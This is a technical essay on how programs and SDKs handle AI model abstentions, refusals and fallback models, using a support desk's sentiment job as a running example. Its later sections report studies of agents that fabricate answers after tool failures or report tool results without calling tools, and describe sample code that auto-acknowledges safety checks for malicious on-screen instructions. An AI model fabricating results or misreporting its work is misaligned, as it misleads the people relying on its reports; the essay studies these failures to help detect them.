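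Once a guess passes validation, the calling code receives it as an ordinary value. Instructor raises an exception containing every failed attempt and the model's raw output, but only if the last attempt also fails. Pydantic AI keeps each retry in the message history with its cause and number, so an integrator can search for them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing users each retry and the actual retry count, and never letting a repair change what a call means. Changing null to "neutral" clearly violates the second recommendation.

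### Loops that accept an abstention

The simplest protection is to make abstention a valid output, so that it doesn't start a retry loop. Pydantic AI normally retries if the model returns nothing usable, but if the output type allows `None`, it accepts an empty output as `None`. Pydantic explains that some models would otherwise be "pushed into producing filler text."

A union type preserves the reason as well. In an example from Pydantic's *Output*, a model that writes database queries returns either `Success` or `InvalidRequest`. The validator tests the query in a `Success` and makes the model retry if the database rejects it, but it returns an `InvalidRequest` unchanged. The desk could treat its sentiments and its `no_answer_reason` the same way.

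Re-asking can even discourage guesses. Both libraries show how to require a verbatim quotation with each extracted fact and reject any quotation that isn't in the source. Pydantic's version includes an instruction to quote exactly or leave the fact out, so the model can pass the check by omitting a fact it can't support. The desk would also need to reject empty quotations, because Python counts an empty string as part of every string. Otherwise, a sentiment with an empty quotation would pass against an empty transcript.

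The best argument for asking again is that some abstentions hide a usable answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which researchers repeated questions that models had answered with "Unknown", this time without that option. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k is about a third. A second attempt might therefore help with a ticket marked "unclear", where there is a transcript to reread, although many of the new answers would still be guesses.

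### Anthropic's fallback models

When a model refuses a request for safety reasons, the evidence needed to answer is usually available, and another model may answer. Anthropic's API has a beta feature that retries refused requests with another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the feature's behavior as of November 2026.

The integrator has to request fallback to another model by adding a `fallbacks` parameter and a beta header. If the parameter is set to `"default"`, Anthropic chooses the fallback model according to the category of the refusal. The integrator can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order. Each has to be on Anthropic's list of permitted fallbacks for the model originally requested. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the fallback, so the integrator still has to handle rate limits and server errors.

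If a classifier refuses the threatening caller's ticket before Claude Fable 5 writes anything, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, the response's `model` field names Opus 4.8. The `content` list starts with a fallback block that identifies both models and gives the category of the refusal, followed by a text block with the answer, "negative".

The response has the same stop reason as an ordinary answer. A separate list, `usage.iterations`, has one entry for each model that ran. If the conversation continues, for example because the desk also wants a summary, the API may send the next request straight to Opus 4.8, because it stores a record of the switch for about an hour. No model refuses that second request, so the response has no fallback block.

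| What happened | `model` field | Fallback block | `usage.iterations` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | Fable 5 | No | No `fallback_message` entry |
| Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered | Opus 4.8 | Yes | A `message` entry for Fable 5 and a `fallback_message` entry for Opus 4.8 |
| The API sent a later turn straight to Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | No | A `fallback_message` entry for Opus 4.8 only |

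A `fallback_message` entry appears both when the fallback model answers and when every model refuses, so Anthropic's sample code also checks the stop reason.

Some refusals have no recommended fallback. For `reasoning_extraction`, the category that covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, Anthropic tells integrators to change the prompt instead. A harmless schema could cause this refusal, because a common trigger is a JSON field named `reasoning` or `thinking`. Integrators can still ask for a short explanation of the answer.

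Some refusals also cost money. Anthropic charges for a refusal before any output if the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with building competing models) or `reasoning_extraction`. It says that these categories have few false positives and that the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Early refusals in other categories are free, but if a refusal comes partway through an output, Anthropic always charges for the input and the output written so far. The integrator also pays for any fallback model that runs after a refusal. Under the older rules in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), all refusals before output were free.

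Server-side fallback doesn't work for batches or for Claude Haiku 5.5. For batches, the desk must collect the refused tickets and resubmit them to another model. For direct requests, Anthropic's SDK has an optional component that retries from the integrator's side. If every model refuses, the component returns the last refusal without raising an error. Integrators can also write the retry themselves. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a token, valid for five minutes, that spares them from paying twice to cache the same conversation.

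### What integrators gain and lose

Built-in fallback lets an integrator get a working handler by setting one extra parameter. This is valuable because many programmers leave their own handlers empty. Fallback also lets legitimate work continue. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, at launch, Anthropic put the share of sessions with a fallback at under 5%.

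The fallback model is often weaker by design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that a blocked biology request goes to Opus 5 because it can give less help to a malicious user. Classifying an angry phone call probably doesn't need the stronger model, but refused tickets aren't a random sample. If threats trigger refusals, the fallback model will classify many of the angriest callers, and any difference in how the two models judge anger will affect that end of the chart most.

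The integrator also no longer sees the refusal as a separate outcome. The fields that record the switch to the fallback model are accurate, but code can easily skip them. Code that searches `content` for text, as Anthropic's own samples do, passes over the fallback block and returns "negative". The shorter `response.content[0].text` would crash when the fallback block comes first, because that block has no text, but it would work on a later turn without the block. Bricken and colleagues warn that usage statistics will be wrong if they are based on the model the integrator requested.

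*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the coding tool Claude Code recorded switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. By contrast, users of Claude's own apps see a notice when the model changes, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Anthropic suggests counting refusals and fallback answers, and alerting someone when the gap between them grows. A growing gap would reveal a part of the program where someone forgot to turn fallback on. This mistake is common in retry buttons and background jobs, because they often build their own requests.

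### Refusals and fallback in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's tool for evaluating models, normally treats a refusal as just another output. The task then usually scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task."

Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 tasks and solves 60 of the other 90. Its score is 60%, although it solved 67% of the tasks it attempted. If the evaluator turns on fallback and a second model solves 5 of the refused tasks, the score rises to 65%, but it now measures the two models together. Inspect records the switch in the output, in the totals for each sample and in its viewer, and it detects later turns that have no fallback block.

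An evaluator who prefers an error can set `fail_on_refusal`, which raises a `ModelRefusalError`. With the other settings at their defaults, the first refusal then stops the whole evaluation, so UK AISI explains how to record the failed sample and continue. An agent running in the same process as Inspect will still suppress the error if its code catches every exception around a model call. If the agent runs in a sandbox, Inspect fails the sample however the agent's code handles the error. A check outside the code that might suppress it therefore protects better than an exception alone.

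Pydantic AI's defaults are more permissive. If a provider marks an output as filtered but includes some text, Pydantic AI treats that text as ordinary output, according to Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error*. The integrator has to add an option to get an exception instead. By default, Pydantic AI's `FallbackModel`, which tries a list of models, moves to the next model only after an API error. The integrator has to configure it to do so after refusals too.

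### A second model has no transcript either

Falling back to another model is a poor response to missing evidence, because the second model receives the same empty ticket. Anthropic's fallback won't start in this case, since only a classifier can trigger it, but a general tool's might. Pydantic AI's `FallbackModel` accepts a function that checks each response to determine whether to try the next model, and an integrator could easily write one that rejects "no answer".

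Such a chain stops at the first model that guesses. If a program had run Usman's untranscribed tickets with required fields through the three Claude models first and GPT-5.5 last, the Claude models would have correctly declined every time, and the program would have saved GPT-5.5's made-up answer. Adding another model that declines to the front of the list would raise the cost without changing the result.

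The program therefore has to check the reason before it retries. If a ticket is marked `no_transcript`, the program should call a model again only when the ticket has changed.

### Default values after the last attempt

When the retries run out, Instructor and Pydantic AI both raise an exception by default. An integrator who wants the nightly run to finish may catch it and save "neutral". With the earlier assumption of independent attempts and a 0.9 chance of abstaining, the 50 tickets would end up like this:

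| Policy | Invented by the model | Saved as neutral by default | Recorded as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then record as missing | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Five attempts, then record as missing | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| One attempt, then save neutral | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Five attempts, then save neutral | 20 | 30 | 0 |

A default can also take effect before the integrator's code sees the output. If a Pydantic class defines a default for `customer_sentiment` and the model leaves the field out, Pydantic fills in the default, such as "neutral". The output passes validation, so there is no error and no retry.

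Instructor's *Handling Missing Data* shows how default values can obscure an abstention even in a type designed to express one. Its `MaybeUser` class has a result, a true-or-false `error` field and a message, and the guide recommends this design as an "escape hatch" that reduces hallucinations. The guide says `error` is true when something goes wrong, but in its example, the input "Unknown user" produces a null result, an `error` of false and no message. These are also the class's default values, so the integrator can't tell whether the model chose them or returned an empty object. Checking for a null result would catch the abstention, but checking only `error` would miss it.

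Defaults do have one advantage over repeated attempts. A default always pushes the desk's chart in the same direction, and if the program logs each one, someone can later remove those tickets and recalculate. The model's guesses could be positive, neutral or negative, so with five attempts and no default, the 20 guesses could put the share of unhappy customers anywhere from 19.6% (190 of 970) to 21.6% (210 of 970). Unless the program also saved the earlier abstentions, nobody could tell which tickets had been guessed.

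## When AI agents write or run the calling code

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a compiler or a search engine. An agent can write the support desk's nightly program, which the compiler then checks as it would a person's code. The agent can also replace the program by calling the sentiment model, reading the output and writing the manager's report itself, in which case there may be no code for a compiler to check.

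### Error handling that no test runs

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that five coding agents had written in Java or Python. About half of those that changed the program itself did not change its tests. For 1,877 merged pull requests, the researchers also ran the project's tests and recorded which of the agent's new lines the tests executed. The tests did not execute 86.0% of the new `try` and `catch` lines in Java and 81.0% of those in Python.

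The Java figure comes from only 43 lines, of which the tests missed 37. The Python figure comes from 1,356 lines, but the tests missed most code of every kind, including 63% of assignments and 90% of `continue` statements. Each line counts under its innermost construct, so a `return` inside a `catch` block probably counts as a `return` rather than as part of the `catch`.

A miss rate doesn't measure how good a handler is. If no test runs them, a handler that swallows an abstention counts the same as one that queues the call for transcription. The study also has no human comparison, and low coverage may be normal for code that runs only when something fails. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 114,134 Java pull requests with and without traces of an agent. In the 95 repositories they could build, they detected no difference in how well the tests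 covered changes to the program. They compared coverage of the changes as a whole, so agents could still be worse at testing error handling.

Untested handlers are a problem for the desk whether a person or an AI agent writes them. If every test ticket has a transcript, the `no_transcript` branch first runs on a real ticket at night. In Python, even a misspelled function name in that branch can go unnoticed until then.

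A single test may not be enough either. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes a system that gives a model a test for an exception and has it write the check that throws it. Among the false positives, the most common problem was an overly lenient check. In one example, a video post may have an embed code or a video file but not both, and the test set the embed code to "something". The original program threw an exception for any embed code that wasn't null, while the model's version let an empty one through. The desk could have the same problem, because a missing transcript might be null, an empty string or a few spaces, and the agent won't learn about the other two from a test that uses null.

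### Type checks that agents switch off

No published study seems to have compared how often agents and people swallow exceptions or catch general types, so there is no agent figure to set beside the 12.4% of catch blocks on GitHub that are empty. There is a direct comparison for TypeScript's `any`, a type that turns off checking for a value:

```typescript
const result: any = await classify(ticket);
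save(ticket, result.customer_sentiment);   // accepted
```

With the union type from earlier, the compiler rejected the second line. With `any`, it accepts the line, and the program passes `undefined` to `save` when a ticket has no transcript.

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 agent-written and 269 human-written pull requests that involved TypeScript types. On average, agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request, and people added it 0.24 times. GitHub Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added, while Cursor added about two and a half for each one it removed.

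Agents also wrote more type assertions and more non-null assertions. A non-null assertion in TypeScript is an exclamation mark, as in Swift, but it has no effect when the program runs. If the value is missing, the program continues with the missing value instead of stopping at that point or substituting a default.

The ninefold difference probably overstates how careless agents are. Lee and colleagues counted uses per pull request without adjusting for size, and agents used more of every advanced type feature they measured, including the safe ones. The data are also from October 2025 or earlier, so they don't describe current agents.

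Lee and colleagues' figures don't suggest that reviewers favored agents. Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of the human ones, which surprised Lee and colleagues, who suggest that reviewers may let type problems through. But projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the human ones, so most of the human ones apparently had no decision yet. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% from agents (45.8 out of 88.4) and 91% from people (25.3 out of 27.9).

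A team can instead tell agents when they may silence the compiler. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system in which agents add types to old JavaScript programs. If an agent can't resolve a type error without changing the program's behavior, it inserts the comment `@ts-expect-error`, which silences the error on the next line. The agent marks real bugs for human review and gives other suppressions a neutral explanation. After every edit, the system compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any change in behavior.

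On two company codebases totaling 81,000 lines, the agents cleared all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for about $25. They left roughly 409 suppression comments, of which Pohle judged 383 necessary and 26 avoidable. Some of the avoidable ones came from bugs the agents suppressed in several places instead of once at the source.

Under this policy, an agent that found the desk's unhandled abstention would mark it as a bug and leave it in place. The chart would still be wrong, but someone could find the cause by searching for the comment. `@ts-expect-error` is also safer than the older `@ts-ignore`, because the compiler reports an error when there is nothing left to suppress. Pohle hasn't yet tested the stricter phase, which adds the null checks that matter most for missing values.

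*CodeCureAgent* (2025) classifies each warning from a code checker as genuine or false, then fixes the genuine ones and suppresses the rest. When five or fewer steps remain, the system strongly urges the agent to produce a fix. This may keep the agent from working endlessly, but it could also encourage it to write whatever clears the warning.

### Cheap branches and cheap placeholders

Agents weaken Bruce Eckel's objection that checked exceptions interrupt the programmer's main work. An agent can write branches for all three of the desk's reasons in seconds, and if the desk adds a fourth, the agent can use the compile errors to find the files to update. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) similarly argues that types catch subtle errors in code the developer didn't write. GitHub sells a coding agent, but the argument is reasonable. Agents can also repair old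 omissions, as in a pull request mentioned in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), where an agent added handling for failed web requests that the program had ignored.

But an agent can write a bad handler just as quickly, and make it look finished. A hurried person might leave an empty block with a "TODO" comment, which a reviewer will recognize as unfinished. An agent might instead log a message, add a comment about "graceful degradation" and return neutral, which reviewers may find harder to question, though no one seems to have measured this.

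The compiler also helps only if the agent runs it. Armin Ronacher, an experienced Python developer, wrote in 2025 that agents produced types but largely ignored them. In his tests, adding a type check made agents perform worse, because they got the code running first and then used up much of their context fixing type errors. His tests were informal, and agents have improved a lot since. But an agent can still skip the type checker in Python, whereas Rust code has to compile before it can run.

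Written instructions seem to be a weak substitute for automatic checks. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) studied how agents add log messages in 4,550 pull requests. Only 4.7% came with explicit instructions about logging, and agents ignored those instructions 67% of the time. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the logs. The study recommends enforcing logging rules with automatic checks. Likewise, a team that tells its agent never to save a default sentiment should have a test that fails if the agent saves one.

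### A tool's error flag

Suppose an agent runs the nightly job itself. It calls a tool named `classify_ticket`, which sends the ticket to the sentiment model and returns the output. The agent reads that output as text, so even if the tool's author wrote it in Rust with a strict result type, the type doesn't constrain what the agent writes next.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has an error flag. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a tool reports a failure by returning a successful response with `isError: true`, which the model reads. A protocol error, such as a call to an unknown tool, never reaches the model. *Errors* lists failed API calls, invalid inputs and violations of business rules as cases for the flag, but not abstentions.

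The developer of `classify_ticket` therefore has to choose whether to set the flag. Without it, "no transcript" looks like any other successful result, but setting it may lead the agent to try again. MCP's designers want agents to retry after invalid inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* made those errors visible to the model so that it could correct its own calls, for instance after trying to book a flight on a past date. Correcting the call can't produce a transcript, so a developer who sets the flag should also state in the message that another attempt won't help.

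### Agents that invent a result

The flag seems to matter a lot. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value the tool hadn't supplied, passed on an unusable value as the answer, or invented a reason for not giving a value. On the 688 questions in the main analysis, 14.1% of responses were dishonest.

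| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the requested value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error or a timeout | error | 0.0% |

The researchers then told the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before each answer, and to choose `FAILED` if the tool had returned no usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6. When the prompt told the model to verify the data but named no alternative to answering, 45 responses were dishonest. This resembles the results for schemas, where instructions worked best when the output had a place for an abstention. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues audited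 includes instructions for what a model should do when a tool fails. Adding the status line to the prompts of three of them reduced dishonesty to between 4% and 6%.

A program can read the status line too. When the model wrote `FAILED`, the rest of the response was honest more than 99% of the time. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have had a perfect score. The desk would also need to test how often the model rejects good results.

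Other agents do worse, even when they can see the error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in nine ways across 2,100 runs. DeepSeek-V4, the best of the four, asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 5.5% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 25.9%. Even when the system denied access to a file, an error that is hard to mistake for data, the rate across all four agents was 15.3%. These tasks took several steps and offered other ways to reach an answer, so agents had more chances to go wrong than with Sethi and colleagues' single questions.

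Partial data caused the most trouble, at 38.3%. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. To check that the content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in three ways. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. Sethi and colleagues' low figure for cut-off data doesn't contradict this, because in their tests the requested value was visibly missing.

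An agent could easily get partial data from the desk's tool. Suppose the tool runs on all 1,000 tickets, drops the 50 abstentions and returns 950 sentiments. The agent would report that 20% of customers were unhappy, which is correct for those 950, but it couldn't tell the manager about the 50 missing tickets because the tool didn't report them.

Telling agents not to fabricate reduced the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7% but didn't help with partial data. Kaynar and colleagues also had a stronger model supervise the agents, with code that checked whether figures in the final answer appeared in the tool outputs or could be recalculated from them. This lowered the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate for partial data fell only to 32.1%. A total computed from half the rows can pass the check because it can be recalculated from those rows.

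An agent may also skip the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) studies agents that report tool results without having made a call. An error flag can't help there, because there is no response to carry it. The desk would have to compare the agent's report with a log of actual calls.

### Doubt that disappears between agents

Agents often pass work to other agents. One might classify the desk's tickets, a second summarize each customer's history, and a third decide whom to call back. If the first agent assigns a 55% chance that "Oh, wonderful, another form" is negative but passes on only "negative", the others receive no sign that the label is uncertain.

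*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names this problem and argues that agents usually pass each other finished decisions, such as a search query or a filled-in field, which look the same whether the choice was obvious or nearly a tie. Once a decision is in a valid format, the next agent tends to trust it too much. In the paper's tests, adding an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model.

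This supports passing doubt along, but it doesn't show how often an agent drops a doubt that another agent has clearly stated. No experiment seems to have measured that for summaries. Even a modest loss would add up. If each agent independently kept a caveat 80% of the time, the caveat would survive three handoffs about 51% of the time (0.8³).

Shi and colleagues want agents to pass on part of the model's internal state, because a single confidence score doesn't explain why a decision is doubtful. They are right about the score, since 55% could result from sarcasm or a garbled recording, which need different remedies. But commercial APIs generally don't expose a model's internal state, and neither a manager nor a compiler could read it. A field giving the reason in words would carry less information but be far easier to use.

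### LACUNA: putting the agent back under a compiler

If an agent acts by writing code, a compiler can check each action after all. In Zhao, Xu and colleagues' *LACUNA* (2026), a program written in Scala asks a model for a value of a fixed type:

```scala
val sentiment = agent[Sentiment]("classify this ticket")
```

The model writes Scala code that should produce a `Sentiment`. LACUNA compiles this code as if a programmer had typed it at that point, and runs it only if it compiles. Otherwise it sends the compiler's errors back to the model and asks again, up to a set limit. LACUNA rejects the code as a whole, so a faulty action can't save half its results before it fails.

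If the model never produces code that compiles, `agent` throws an `EvalCompileException`, which is unchecked, as Scala's exceptions are by default. A variant, `agentSafe`, returns a result type that is either a `Success` containing the value or a `Failure` containing the compiler's messages.

In both versions, failure means the code didn't compile. For a ticket with no transcript, the model can write `Sentiment.Neutral`, which compiles, so `agentSafe` reports success. The retry loop may make such made-up answers more likely. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the task asks for a default user name or null if there is none, but the declared type is text that can't be null. The model returns null, as asked, and the compiler rejects it. On a retry, the easiest way to get the code to compile would be to make up a name.

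As with a schema, the desk could fix this by asking for `Either[NoAnswer, Sentiment]`, Scala's type for a value that is one of two alternatives. If a second agent then writes code that uses this value as a plain `Sentiment`, LACUNA rejects the code before it runs. It also rejects a match that omits one of the three reasons. So unlike an agent that only reads text, an agent that acts through typed code has to handle an abstention.

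Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that well-typed code can still be wrong. In another of their examples, the model writes code that looks up the time of a meeting and emails it to a colleague. They present the code as valid, but if the lookup finds nothing, it uses `getOrElse("TBD")`, and the colleague would receive a reminder that the meeting is "TBD".

*SPL* (2026), a language for combining model calls, defines a separate exception for refusals, `ModelRefused`, but detects them by searching the output for typical phrases, so it could miss a refusal with unusual wording. It also defines an exception for hallucinations but cannot yet detect them automatically.

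Models also solved fewer tasks with LACUNA than with ordinary tool calls. On 392 customer service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", but a drop of 14 percentage points would matter to most businesses. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the success rate fell from 33.2% to 29.1%, and the compiler rejected 89% of the code the model wrote for one group of tasks. Stronger models might narrow the gap. A more familiar language might also help, since models have probably seen much less Scala than Python.

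## Interface designs that make an abstention hard to ignore, and their costs

Suppose a provider wants to write a Python SDK that keeps the support desk's integrator from overlooking the 50 abstentions. The mechanisms it needs already exist in various languages and SDKs, so the provider would mostly have to combine them.

### One SDK for the ticket desk

```python
Sentiment = Literal["positive", "neutral", "negative"]
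Reason = Literal["no_transcript", "no_customer_speech",
                 "unclear", "refused", "other"]

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Answer:
    text: Sentiment
    model: str                  # the model that answered

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Abstention:
    reason: Reason
    detail: str                 # the provider's own code or wording

    if not TYPE_CHECKING:       # the type checker skips this part
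        @property
        def text(self):
            raise AbstentionError(self.reason, self.detail)

def classify(ticket: Ticket) -> Answer | Abstention: ...

def text_ignoring_abstentions(result: Answer | Abstention,
                              default: Sentiment) -> Sentiment: ...
```

The integrator's first attempt will probably be `save(ticket, classify(ticket).text)`. A type checker rejects this line because `classify` may return an `Abstention`, which has no `text` field. The line can no longer save "There is no transcript" as a sentiment, since that sentence is now in the `detail` field of a different type. But separate types don't help a team that runs no type checker, or a coding agent that annotates the result as `Any`.

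The `text` accessor catches abstentions that the type checker misses. At runtime, reading `text` on an abstention raises an `AbstentionError` that gives the reason. Without the accessor, Python would still raise an error, but it would report a missing attribute, which looks like a typo. As with `unwrap` in Rust, the code that is quickest to write stops on an abstention. Anthropic's sample code instead returns an empty string when a response has no text.

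A catch-all handler can catch the accessor's exception along with every other error. Python offers a partial defense, because `except Exception` doesn't catch exceptions based directly on the more general class `BaseException`, such as the one raised when a user presses Ctrl+C. If the provider based `AbstentionError` directly on that class, most catch-all handlers would miss it. But the handlers that keep one failed request from bringing down a whole web service would miss it too, so an ordinary exception is probably the better choice for most SDKs.

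Integrators with a good reason to use a default can call `text_ignoring_abstentions(result, default="neutral")`, which logs the abstention and returns the default. Its long name lets a reviewer find every use with one search, whereas a search for `unwrap_or` in a Rust program would also turn up harmless defaults such as port numbers. But integrators can get the same value with `"neutral" if isinstance(result, Abstention) else result.text`, which logs nothing and wouldn't appear in the reviewer's search. If the provider made the opt-out more awkward, say by requiring a written justification, more integrators would write that line instead.

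Each reason in the list calls for a different action, except "other", which is for reasons that the provider adds after the integrator installs the SDK. Anthropic sorts its refusals by policy area instead. It names five categories, and the category is null for a refusal that fits none of them. Integrators should treat null as a permanent value. Anthropic also warns them not to parse the explanation, because the wording can change. The desk needs only one reason for all refusals, with Anthropic's category in `detail`. A short list removes the need to search error messages for keywords, but the integrator can still handle every reason with one wildcard branch, and the model can pick the wrong reason.

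The `model` field shows whether a fallback model answered. If the desk's `save` function accepts a bare sentiment, the integrator will discard this field in the same line that reads the text. The desk can prevent this by making `save` accept only a whole `Answer` or `Abstention` and store the model or the reason in a separate column. If a chart then mixes two models' judgments, the column shows which model made each one, although nobody has to look at it.

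Providers have made some changes that make abstentions easier to detect. Integrators using Anthropic's SDK for building agents previously had to turn on partial streaming and search the stream for a refusal. The final result message now includes the stop reason.

### Servers that reject the next request

An API can enforce a rule on every program that uses it, in any language and without a type checker. When Claude calls a tool, its response contains a `tool_use` block with an ID. The program has to run the tool and return a `tool_result` block with the same ID at the start of its next message. If a result is missing, Anthropic's API rejects the request with a 400 error that gives the reason.

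Programs can break this rule by accident. One project's troubleshooting page, *“tool_use ids without tool_result” error*, explains that a program shortening a long conversation to fit the context window may cut a tool's result but keep the call. In a proposed fix for another program, altendky (2026) describes the error as widespread and says that it makes users' sessions unrecoverable. This can happen even if the tool itself worked.

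A similar rule already exists for warnings. OpenAI's computer-use models look at screenshots and return actions such as clicks, which the integrator's program carries out. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* explains that the server also checks for malicious instructions on the screen and for irrelevant or sensitive websites. If it finds any, the response lists the warnings under `pending_safety_checks`, each with an ID, and the program has to send them back as `acknowledged_safety_checks` in its next request. Microsoft tells integrators to have the end user review the action first.

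A developer who didn't send the acknowledgement got a 400 error and posted a question, *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, asking how to stop the error or have the model ignore it. Some sample code makes the checks easy to ignore. Google has a similar rule for Gemini, but the confirmation function in its sample prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without asking anyone. The starter code in Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* acknowledges every check automatically, though Steel advises turning this off in production. Microsoft's sample, however, waits for someone to type "y".

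Conversely, the user anant-acog reported clicking "Yes" in the confirmation dialog of Google's agent toolkit and still getting a 400 error, apparently because the toolkit hadn't passed the acknowledgement on.

The server also can't enforce the rule until after the action, because the program sends its acknowledgement together with a screenshot taken afterwards. A program that ignores the warning has already clicked by the time the server rejects its request. OpenAI's newer guide, *Computer use*, tells integrators to treat confirmation policy as part of their own product design.

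A provider could require the same kind of acknowledgement for abstentions. The response would give each abstention an ID, and the next request in the conversation would have to repeat the ID and report what the program did, such as "queued" or "ignored". This might suit an agent that takes many steps in one conversation. A milder form already exists. According to Anthropic, a program that continues a conversation after a refusal will keep getting refusals unless it removes or rewords the refused turn.

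This rule wouldn't work for the desk, which sends each ticket as a separate request, so there is no follow-up for the server to reject. The provider could apply the rule to the desk's whole account and reject ticket 21 until the program acknowledges the abstention on ticket 20. But the desk may send its tickets in parallel or as one batch of 1,000, and a program that crashed before acknowledging an abstention would be locked out the next night. For single calls, it is better for the server to return the abstention itself with an error status, as Google does for blocked requests, although a catch-all handler can suppress that too.

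Libraries can also meet the server's requirement without the integrator doing anything. LiteLLM's *Message Sanitization for Tool Calling for anthropic models* describes a setting that automatically repairs tool calls with no result. A component from CloudWeGo inserts a message that the call "was canceled". That is true in CloudWeGo's example, where the user had interrupted to say the call wasn't needed. If an SDK acknowledged abstentions the same way, the server's records would show that the desk had dealt with all 50 tickets even though its integrator didn't know about the abstentions.

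### Tests and linters

A team can check whether its program loses abstentions by running it on a request that is certain to produce one. In 2025, Anthropic's refusal guide listed a string that triggered a refusal when used as the prompt, so integrators could test the real API response, the SDK and their own handler together. The current guide no longer lists it. If such a string also works inside a longer prompt, a customer who knows it could force a refusal by including it in a message. A test setting in the request, outside the prompt, would be safer.

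Without such a setting, the team can save a sample refusal and use it in tests in place of a live response. The sample should have an empty `content` list, because code that reads the first block crashes on an empty list. For missing evidence, the desk needs two tests. One sends an untranscribed ticket to the live model to see whether it abstains. The other gives the program a saved `no_transcript` abstention, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the live model guesses.

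After each test, the number of saved sentiments plus the number of recorded abstentions should equal the number of tickets, and no untranscribed ticket should have a sentiment. The desk can run the same check on the real data every night. This check would catch a default no matter how the integrator wrote it, including the `isinstance` line that avoids the SDK's opt-out.

Linters, which search code for suspicious patterns, are less thorough. Error Prone's *EmptyCatch* flags empty `catch` blocks in Java, but only as a warning. It cites Google's style guide, under which doing nothing is "very rarely correct" and needs a comment explaining why. By default, Checkstyle's *EmptyCatchBlock* accepts an empty block with any comment, and one of its examples passes with the comment "no handling". A team can configure Checkstyle to accept only a particular comment, such as "This is expected", but a programmer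 can copy that comment into any block.

Neither rule covers a block that sets the sentiment to neutral, because that block isn't empty. The desk would do better with its own rule that flags every use of `text_ignoring_abstentions` and every `AbstentionError` handler that doesn't save a reason or pass the exception on.

### A guard in front of the model

Types and linters can't detect when a model that used to abstain on empty tickets starts to guess. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) proposed a guard against a closely related problem, in which image-labeling services changed their outputs over time without notice or a new version number. For example, the top label for one photo changed from "skiing" in November 2018 to "snow" in March 2019.

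The guard is a proxy server between the program and the service:

1. The developer supplies a set of labeled images typical of the application, and sets limits on how much the outputs may change.
2. The proxy sends the images to the service, stores the results, and gives the program a token that represents them.
3. The program includes the token in every request.
4. On a schedule, such as once a day, the proxy sends the images again. If the results have changed by more than the limits allow, the old token is no longer valid.
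5. The proxy rejects the program's next request with the status code 412 and a specific reason, such as a missing expected label. The service itself would have returned its usual 200.

The developer can choose a milder response. In warning mode, the proxy passes the output on and also sends it to a separate address for someone to deal with. In info mode, it only writes to a log.

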